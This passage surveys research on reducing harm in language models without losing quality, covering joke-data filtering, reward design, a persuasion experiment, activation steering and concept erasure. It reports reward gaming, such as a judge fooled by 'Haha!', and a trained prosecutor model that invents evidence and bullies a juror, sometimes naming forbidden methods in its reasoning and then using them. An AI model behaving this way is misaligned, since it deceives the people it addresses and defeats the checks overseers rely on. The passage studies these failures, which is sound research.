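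*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a working system that generates many varied jokes and chooses among them with a model trained on people's preferences. It recommends adding an explicit safety filter, because humour easily becomes offensive.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also filter the jokes before training. In *CleanComedy*, Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues (2024) combined several large joke collections and removed duplicates. They also removed jokes that classifiers labelled toxic, racist, political or insulting, and all jokes on topics such as religion, disability and divorce. About 44,000 English and 41,000 Russian jokes remained.

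They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the filtered jokes and trained it further on people's funniness ratings. At least three volunteers rated each of 100 jokes per group for funniness and said whether they found it inappropriate. The table shows the English results.

| Source of the jokes | Funniness (1 to 5) | Judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Collection before toxicity filtering | 2.72 | 26.1% |
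| Filtered collection | 2.96 | 11.4% |
| Llama trained on the filtered jokes | 2.11 | 13.4% |
| The same model, then trained on ratings | 2.02 | 15.4% |
| Llama's standard chat version | 2.65 | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 9.3% |

Filtering more than halved the share of inappropriate jokes without making the collection less funny, and the Russian results were similar. The collection became slightly funnier, but that could be due to chance. Since people made these judgements, this is good evidence that many existing jokes are both funny and inoffensive. It doesn't show that anyone could have cleaned up the discarded jokes and kept them funny.

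Both trained models were less funny than Llama's standard chat version and more often inappropriate, so training on clean jokes didn't improve the tradeoff between humor and inappropriateness. Vikhorev and colleagues didn't train a model on the unfiltered jokes, which would have shown whether the filtering or the training method caused these results. They suggest that people may have found their Russian models' jokes boring because less toxic jokes score lower, but their filtered jokes scored at least as high as the unfiltered ones in both languages.

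*Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of computer-generated humour, still lists training on human preferences as a promising direction for reducing offence.

### Training for humour and good writing

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to be good company while doing office tasks with a partner. The reward was a weighted sum of the predicted chance that a listener would laugh and terms for staying on topic and avoiding repetition and stray formatting. It therefore discouraged nonsense and repetition rather than insults.

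In the final run, the overall score rose by 0.090, from 0.652 to 0.742, and the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The laughter measure rose by only 0.009, below the target of 0.015 Larson had set in advance. Given how the score combines its parts, the extra laughter can account for only about 0.005 of the overall gain, so the model mostly learned to avoid faults. An earlier run that gave laughter three times the weight of either of the other two parts also produced no clear gain in laughter.

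A combined score can therefore improve a great deal while the target quality hardly changes. The judges were all automated and easy to fool. Adding "Haha!" to a reply greatly raised the predicted chance of laughter until Larson removed such cues from the judge's input.

Larson also tested a measure of surprise that didn't separate wit from nonsense. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words were in random order. A fluency check then blocked the scrambled replies but also rejected some witty ones. The surprising wording that makes a reply witty can also cause a program to classify it as nonsense, so a filter for nonsense can remove witty replies.

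*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had more success with creative writing. Its two goals were literary quality and following instructions, such as a word limit. The model writes several drafts for each request, and the program lowers the score of every draft that breaks an instruction until it falls below the group's average. Suppose three drafts score 8, 7 and 4, and the first is too long. Subtracting 4 from its score gives 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5, so training encourages only the second draft. This amounts to using a separate λ for each request, just high enough that training never encourages a draft that breaks an instruction.

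The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training reward | Won against an expert-chosen answer | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.9% | 74.8% |
| Quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% |
| Rules only | 1.2% | 83.9% |
| Both, with equal fixed weights | 6.4% | 73.9% |
| Both, with the adjustable penalty | 11.6% | 79.0% |

The adjustable penalty beat the equal weights on both measures, so it moved the frontier outwards among these methods. Language models gave these scores, but people who rated 200 samples also preferred the new method overall. The researchers tried only one fixed weighting, so another might have come closer to the adjustable penalty's results.

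Length may have been a shared cause here. Training on quality alone pushed the average answer above 1,400 tokens, and answers that long break word limits. But good writing doesn't have to be long, so the model could find other ways to improve quality. Separating the goals would be harder if every good draft for a request broke a rule. The program drops any request whose drafts all fail, so the model learns nothing from the requests where the two goals conflict most.

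### Training a persuader not to cheat

Persuasion is a harder test because the forbidden methods are effective. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. One language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence. Another played the juror and, after each of three speeches, gave the probability that it would convict.

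When the only reward was the change in the juror's belief, training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Against a juror who started at 10%, the average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. Invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six.

Misrepresentation, invented facts and telling the juror what to believe were among the methods most strongly associated with a larger gain. The experiment may have exaggerated this association, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. This made an invented fact as convincing as a real one, and no defence lawyer could challenge it. But logical argument and other honest methods were also associated with larger gains, so the model had alternatives to learn.

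Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each forbidden method it used from a list of 11. The largest possible gain, 90 percentage points, was worth 0.9, so using three forbidden methods cancelled it. In some runs, they first trained the prosecutor on 614 persuasive exchanges by GPT-5.4-mini that contained none of the forbidden methods.

| Training | Model | Gain in the juror's belief | Forbidden methods per trial |
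|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Qwen3-4B | +27% | −57% |
| Penalty | Qwen3-8B | +26% | −55% |
| Clean examples, then penalty | Qwen3-4B | +31% | −72% |
| Clean examples, then penalty | Qwen3-8B | +49% | −61% |

Models trained with the penalty were more persuasive and cheated less than they did before reinforcement learning. They cheated less than the models trained on persuasion alone, but lost much of the persuasiveness. Starting with clean examples improved this trade-off for both models, probably because it gave them better honest arguments to build on.

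Without the penalty, the effects of instructions and clean examples did not last. Listing forbidden methods in the prompt reduced their use by only 6% and 14%, and further training on persuasion brought them back. The model sometimes listed the forbidden methods correctly in its written reasoning, then used them in the speech anyway.

The penalty reduced bullying much more than deception. One reason may be that it counted each method only once per trial, so ten invented facts drew the same penalty as one. Penalizing every invented fact might work better. No human judges took part, and the same model played the juror, identified forbidden methods during training and measured them afterwards, so prosecutors may have learned to cheat in ways that model missed.

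### Pairs that differ only in the harm

Developers can train on pairs of texts that are equally good but differ in how harmful they are, rather than adding a penalty for harm. Direct preference optimisation makes the harmless text more probable relative to the harmful one, without a separate reward model. Because the two texts are equally good, preferring the harmless one does not favour lower quality.

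The two jokes in each pair must be equally funny. Suppose the harmless joke is the duller one in 80 of 100 pairs. A model could get those 80 right by preferring the duller joke, without learning anything about insults. If the jokes were equally funny, that preference would do no better than chance.

Good pairs are easy to make when the harm is a by-product, but not when it shares a cause with the quality, because cutting the shared feature also ruins the joke. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) removed the wordplay from well-known jokes with as few changes as possible. In one edited version, the scarecrow wins an award "because he did very good work", which is no longer a joke. These edits removed wordplay rather than harm, but an editor who cuts a stereotype that the punchline depends on will have the same problem.

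The editor then needs a substitute, and finding one takes skill. *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (Hofstadter and Gabora, 1989) describes how a group of researchers tried to turn two sexual jokes into non-sexual ones with the same structure. In the first joke, a man tells his doctor that he can now bend his erections by hand, which he couldn't do when he was young, and asks whether he is getting stronger or weaker.

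The group's first version was about a woman who can now solve all the puzzles she invents, and they found it less funny than the original. In the next, God can no longer make a stone too heavy for him to lift, and asks whether he is getting more or less omnipotent. This version got much more laughter than the original, perhaps partly because the group knew it was a translation. Their version of the second joke, about a lion tamer, seemed less funny than the original, but they hadn't worked on it for long.

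Even experts needed several attempts to produce one good pair, and training usually takes hundreds or thousands of pairs. Developers could instead pair existing harmful and harmless jokes that have similar funniness ratings. They could draw these from the benchmark *Harm or Humor*, which contains 3,000 jokes labeled for harm. But the jokes in each pair would differ in much more than harm, and a model could learn any of those differences.

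A program that checks the match may also be biased. *This joke is [MASK]* (2022) examined the training examples that most influenced a humour classifier when it recognised a joke. The ten most influential had an average offence score of 1.39, compared with 0.64 for all the examples. If a checking program overrates how funny offensive jokes are, it will reject some well-matched pairs because it scores the harmless joke too low by comparison.

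Matched examples also have to train the right behaviour. Wei and colleagues altered one detail in real pieces of evidence and trained their prosecutor models to tell the false versions from the true ones. They became almost perfect at spotting invented evidence but used forbidden methods about as often as before.

### Losses that come from the training itself

Quality can drop after training against a harm even when the two aren't coupled. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, studied gender stereotypes in two small models, BERT and Llama 3.2 1B. They swapped the gendered words in news articles, so that a cardiologist who had been "he" became "she", and trained the models on the edited articles. Stereotyping fell, but so did accuracy on a separate task, judging whether a text is positive or negative.

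The original articles served as a control because they differed from the altered ones only in gendered words. Training on them reduced accuracy about as much, so the loss came mainly from forgetting, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment on warmth, and removing the stereotypes added little. On these measures, which relied on benchmarks rather than people, the models only moved along the frontier, but a training method that caused less forgetting might move the frontier outwards. Adding articles without gendered words made the forgetting worse, and penalising the model for changing its predictions didn't help either.

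That kind of penalty worked better in another setting. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which also made its answers worse on unrelated subjects. They treated the medical behaviour as a skill to keep and its spread as the harm to prevent. They also gave the model about 300 examples of good answers on other topics.

Adding these examples to the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. Two methods improved this trade-off most, though neither eliminated it. One penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on the good examples, and the other used direct preference optimisation on pairs of good and bad answers. A language model judged the results.

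The penalty may have worked here because it applied only to examples of behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Liu and colleagues seem to have applied their penalty to the same predictions training was supposed to change.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which users proposed only correct answers. The model got better at arithmetic, but it also learned to agree with wrong answers. The most promising method removed the part of each update that affected examples of polite disagreement, which is the same right-angle idea as in the vector model, but the results varied widely between six runs.

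*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to ask for the unwanted trait during training and leave out the request afterwards. For instance, a developer could train a model on funny but insulting jokes with the instruction "write an insulting joke". The instruction already makes insults likely, so there is less pressure during training for the model to become insulting by default.

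*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compared this with several other methods in nine settings. Inoculation prompting was among the best, and the penalty that Azarbal and colleagues favoured did worse on average, so the best available trade-off had improved again. But the leading methods still made different trade-offs, and one that strongly suppressed the unwanted trait also kept less of the wanted one. With insulting jokes, the result would probably depend on why they were funny. A model could learn a clever twist without the insult, but if the twist depended on a stereotype, the model would also have to learn a substitute for the stereotype.

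## Can the harmful part be removed inside the model?

Penalties and matched examples change what a model learns. Developers can also edit the numbers that a trained model computes as it writes. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for insulting text tend to lie on one side of those for harmless text, a developer can shift the model's activations towards the harmless side.

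### Finding a direction and using it

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used the usual method to find a direction for each behaviour. For each one, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, in a layer near the middle of the model, and averaged the differences within pairs. The behaviour's direction, v, is this average scaled to length one.

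Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α gives more of the behaviour and a negative α gives less. Developers can also project the direction out, which subtracts exactly as much of v as h contains:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) was an early paper on the method. It gave the difference between "Love" and "Hate" as an example of a direction, and reported that steering made text less toxic.

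Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. Lambert explains that extracting a vector is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. They can also just monitor how far the model's activations move along the vector, which might reveal growing flattery before users notice it. Researchers later built ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them by addition and subtraction.

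### What subtraction does when directions overlap

A two-dimensional example shows how removing an insult can also remove the humour. The direction for funniness is (1, 0) and the direction for insult is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A joke with vector h has a reading of h·v on each direction v.

| | Activations | Funniness | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original joke | (5, 5) | 5 | 7 |
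| Insult projected out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Insult removed, funniness restored | (5, −3.75) | 5 | 0 |

Projection removes seven units along the insult direction, and 60% of each unit was also funniness, so the funniness reading falls by 4.2. The last row shows that a harmless joke can have the original funniness reading. Reaching it takes an edit of 8.75 units instead of 7, and larger edits are more likely to make a model write nonsense.

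Subtracting a fixed amount is even cruder. A harmless joke at (4, −3) has an insult reading of zero, but subtracting seven units of insult would still lower its funniness reading from 4 to −0.2.

The overlap may come from the examples instead of the model. Suppose the model represents insult as (0, 1), at right angles to funniness, but the insulting examples are on average four units more insulting and three units funnier than the harmless ones. The average difference is then (3, 4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8), the direction in the table. Subtracting it would remove humour even though the model represents humour separately from insult. Pairing insulting examples with equally funny harmless ones would avoid this mistake, but such pairs are hard to write.

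### How often steering changes something else

Ong and colleagues steered three small models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the results on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested were linked. The typical link changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in a random direction changed it by about 0.007. People who rated some of the outputs blind reproduced the scoring model's ordering on only four of 15 behaviours, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

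The overlap between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. In the two-dimensional example, adding a unit of insult raises funniness by 0.6, and adding a unit of funniness raises insult by the same amount. But in one real model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. So even if a developer finds that the directions for wit and insult are at right angles, subtracting one may still change the other.

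One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Many directions made the models more expansive or more terse, whatever else they did. This could matter a great deal for jokes, since a punchline that comes with an explanation is rarely funny. Subtracting an insult direction might spoil jokes by making them wordy, even if they would have been just as funny without the insults.

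*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first called SteeringControl, tested five steering methods on three models, focusing on behaviours that matter for safety. Attempts to reduce bias closed less than a fifth of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, and they also changed how often two of the models gave unsupported or contradictory answers. Attempts to reduce such answers shifted the models' agreement with political statements, with effects ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. Average changes in reasoning were below 2%.

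The benchmark's interventions worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy by up to 76%. But one of them stops models from refusing harmful requests, and it consistently made social behaviour worse, so the 76% figure doesn't reliably indicate the side effects of removing a harm.

Some side effects depended on how the researchers found the direction. Two methods aimed to stop Llama 3.1 8B from making unsupported claims. With one, the model also contradicted the provided text less often, and with the other it did so more often. Because this side effect changed with the method, it can't be an unavoidable result of trying to stop unsupported claims.

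Siu and colleagues also tried steering the model only when a prompt resembled those that needed it. This usually reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias because the relevant prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Insults in jokes would probably cause the same problem, because you can't tell from a request for a light-bulb joke that the punchline will insult New Yorkers.

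### Steering compared with asking

Developers can often get the same change by asking for it in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small models, using concepts such as topics and styles. Each row below shows a method on the smaller model, at the strength that worked best overall. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
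|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of averages, fixed strength | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Learned direction, adjustable strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The basic method did worse than the prompt on every measure. The learned direction had a stronger effect than the prompt but made answers less relevant. Across a wider set of side effects, every steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also did more damage, and the damage generally grew with the strength of the edit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a larger loss, with coherence averaging 49.3 under steering and about 88 with prompts.

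Both studies mainly tested adding a trait. Subtracting one could cost less if the model rarely shows it, but neither study settles that.

### The closest test on humour and toxicity

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) simultaneously steered models towards humour, away from toxicity and towards one of nine languages. Their method learns to set the strength of each steering direction based on the model's current activations, and it trains these adjustments together to take account of their combined effects.

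The table averages the results for three of their nine models. The score, out of 100, combines several automated ratings and falls sharply if any one of them is low.

| Method | All nine languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 81.6 | 98.0 |
| Fixed strength | 63.1 | 82.5 |
| Jointly trained, adjustable strength | 91.8 | 93.8 |

Adjustable steering did best overall, but in English the prompt did better in all three models. Much of steering's advantage therefore came from languages in which the prompt worked less well. Steering also lowered accuracy on knowledge tests. When it combined a language with one behaviour, the average accuracy of two Llama models fell from 70.7% to 63.9% with adjustable steering and to 41.6% with fixed steering.

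These results show that a model can produce responses that other models rate as both humorous and non-toxic, but not whether people would find them funny. A response full of cheerful puns could score high, and the researchers didn't compare such responses with ruder ones to the same prompts.

Research on toxicity alone leaves the same gap. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports a strong reduction in toxicity with little loss of usefulness. It measured usefulness with a test of general knowledge and perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. A method could do well on both measures and still ruin the model's jokes, since a good punchline is often hard to predict.

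### Erasing a concept

Steering pushes activations along a direction, whereas concept erasure tries to remove all information about a concept. *LEACE* (2023) solved this problem exactly for linear classifiers, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the activations. It makes the smallest edit, measured by average squared distance, that prevents any such classifier from predicting the concept better than a constant guess.

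This is possible because a linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activations. If insulting and harmless jokes have the same average activations, the classifier's average output is the same for both. Any variation around that average can't help either, as long as its errors are scored with a convex loss, the kind that developers normally use to train linear classifiers. LEACE therefore only has to make the averages equal:

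r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering direction is the same operation when the activations already average zero and need no rescaling.

Other detectors can still tell the two groups apart when their averages are equal. Suppose that after the edit every harmless joke has a value of 0 on some feature, while three-quarters of the insulting jokes have a value of 1 and the rest have −3. Both groups average zero, so the guarantee holds. But a detector that flags every value other than 0 would catch all the insulting jokes. Ranking the jokes by this value would also place an insulting joke above a harmless one three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*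 (2026) makes the same point about ranking. The later layers of a language model aren't linear, so they may still be able to use the remaining information.

LEACE also removes some information about funniness if funniness and insult are correlated. If 80% of the insulting jokes and 60% of the harmless ones are funny, a feature that tracks funniness has different averages in the two groups, and LEACE has to remove that difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition that protects the relationship between the activations and a chosen quality. This can't work if insult and funniness vary with the activations in exactly the same direction, because the edit would have to both delete that direction and leave it unchanged.

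A milder option is to require equal averages only among equally funny jokes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this kind of condition with erasure across the whole dataset. The milder condition would let the model keep the difference between 80% and 60%, but a detector could then use funniness as a weak clue that a joke is insulting.

### What perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much information can survive if no detector of any kind can recover the concept. If X is the original activations and A is the concept, the limit is H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

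Suppose the activations distinguish four equally common kinds of joke: funny and insulting, funny and harmless, dull and insulting, and dull and harmless. Identifying the kind takes two bits of information, one for whether the joke is insulting and one for whether it is funny. Perfectly erasing the first leaves at most one bit, which can preserve all the information about whether the joke is funny.

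If insulting jokes are funny more often than harmless ones, information about how funny a joke is also helps predict whether it is insulting. Erasing all information about insult must therefore remove some information about funniness, for the same reason that a harm-blind scorer must make errors. If every funny joke in the data is insulting and every dull one is harmless, perfect erasure leaves no information about funniness. This limit depends on the data, so adding funny, harmless jokes would weaken the connection and preserve more information about funniness.

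The paper also compared existing methods on artificial data. LEACE and another linear method kept most of the information but left the concept detectable, while two nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost much of the other information. The paper's new method reached the theoretical limit when the two groups had matching distributions. With real text, developers have to estimate those distributions, which is difficult with so many dimensions.

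Hiding the concept of insult from a model might not stop it from insulting people. It could still repeat an insulting punchline it had memorised, and it would have lost information that could have helped it avoid doing so.

### Overlap in the model or a shared cause in the audience

If steering away from insults makes a model's jokes less funny, the model may represent wit and insult in overlapping ways, perhaps because its training text often contained both. Retraining the model on witty, harmless jokes might separate them, and another model might represent them separately from the start. In Siu and colleagues' political results, reducing the same fault moved two models in opposite political directions, which suggests that such links can be accidental.

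Alternatively, the audience may need the harmful feature to get the joke, as with the stereotype in the light-bulb joke. Editing the model doesn't change what listeners have heard about New Yorkers. If retraining only removes the stereotype, the joke fails, even if the model cleanly separates wit from insult. Retraining may instead make the model better at finding substitutes such as the spies, though even a substitute may fail at a roast.

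We can't use the geometry of the activations to distinguish these explanations, because people could either need the insult or do without it whether the directions overlap or are at right angles.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people still find a model's jokes funny when a toxicity direction is subtracted as it writes them. Researchers could start with Dogra and colleagues' unfinished jokes, along with setups from jokes that weren't stereotypical. They could extract the direction from pairs matched for funniness, then have the model finish each joke with and without the direction subtracted. They would also need a version that subtracts a random direction of the same size, to measure the damage from steering in general, and a version in which the prompt asks for a harmless joke.

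One group of people would rate how funny the jokes are, and another would rate how offensive they are. About 200 setups would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of funniness from steering if the loss were a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences in funniness ratings between paired jokes.

Comedians could then write harmless punchlines for the same setups, so that the researchers could compare three sets of jokes.

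| Steered jokes, compared with unsteered | Comedians' harmless jokes, compared with unsteered | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As funny | As funny or less funny | The model didn't need the harm |
| Less funny | As funny | The limit is in the model or the steering method |
| Less funny | Less funny | The audience needs the harmful feature, or the comedians missed a good substitute |

In the second case, the researchers could retrain the model on the comedians' jokes, extract the direction again and repeat the test. If the loss disappeared, they would know the overlap had been in the model.

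Nobody seems to have tested steering directly on persuasion and falsehood either. Researchers could extract a falsehood direction from pairs of equally persuasive arguments, one accurate and one invented, and subtract it while a model argues for and against conspiracy theories. If steering mainly weakened the case for the theories, as Costello and colleagues' instruction to be truthful did, the model probably just lacked good true claims to support a false conclusion. If steering weakened debunking just as much, and subtracting a random direction did not, the edit was probably removing persuasiveness along with falsehood. The researchers should also test what participants believe afterwards, because a model that stops inventing facts may still mislead people with true ones.
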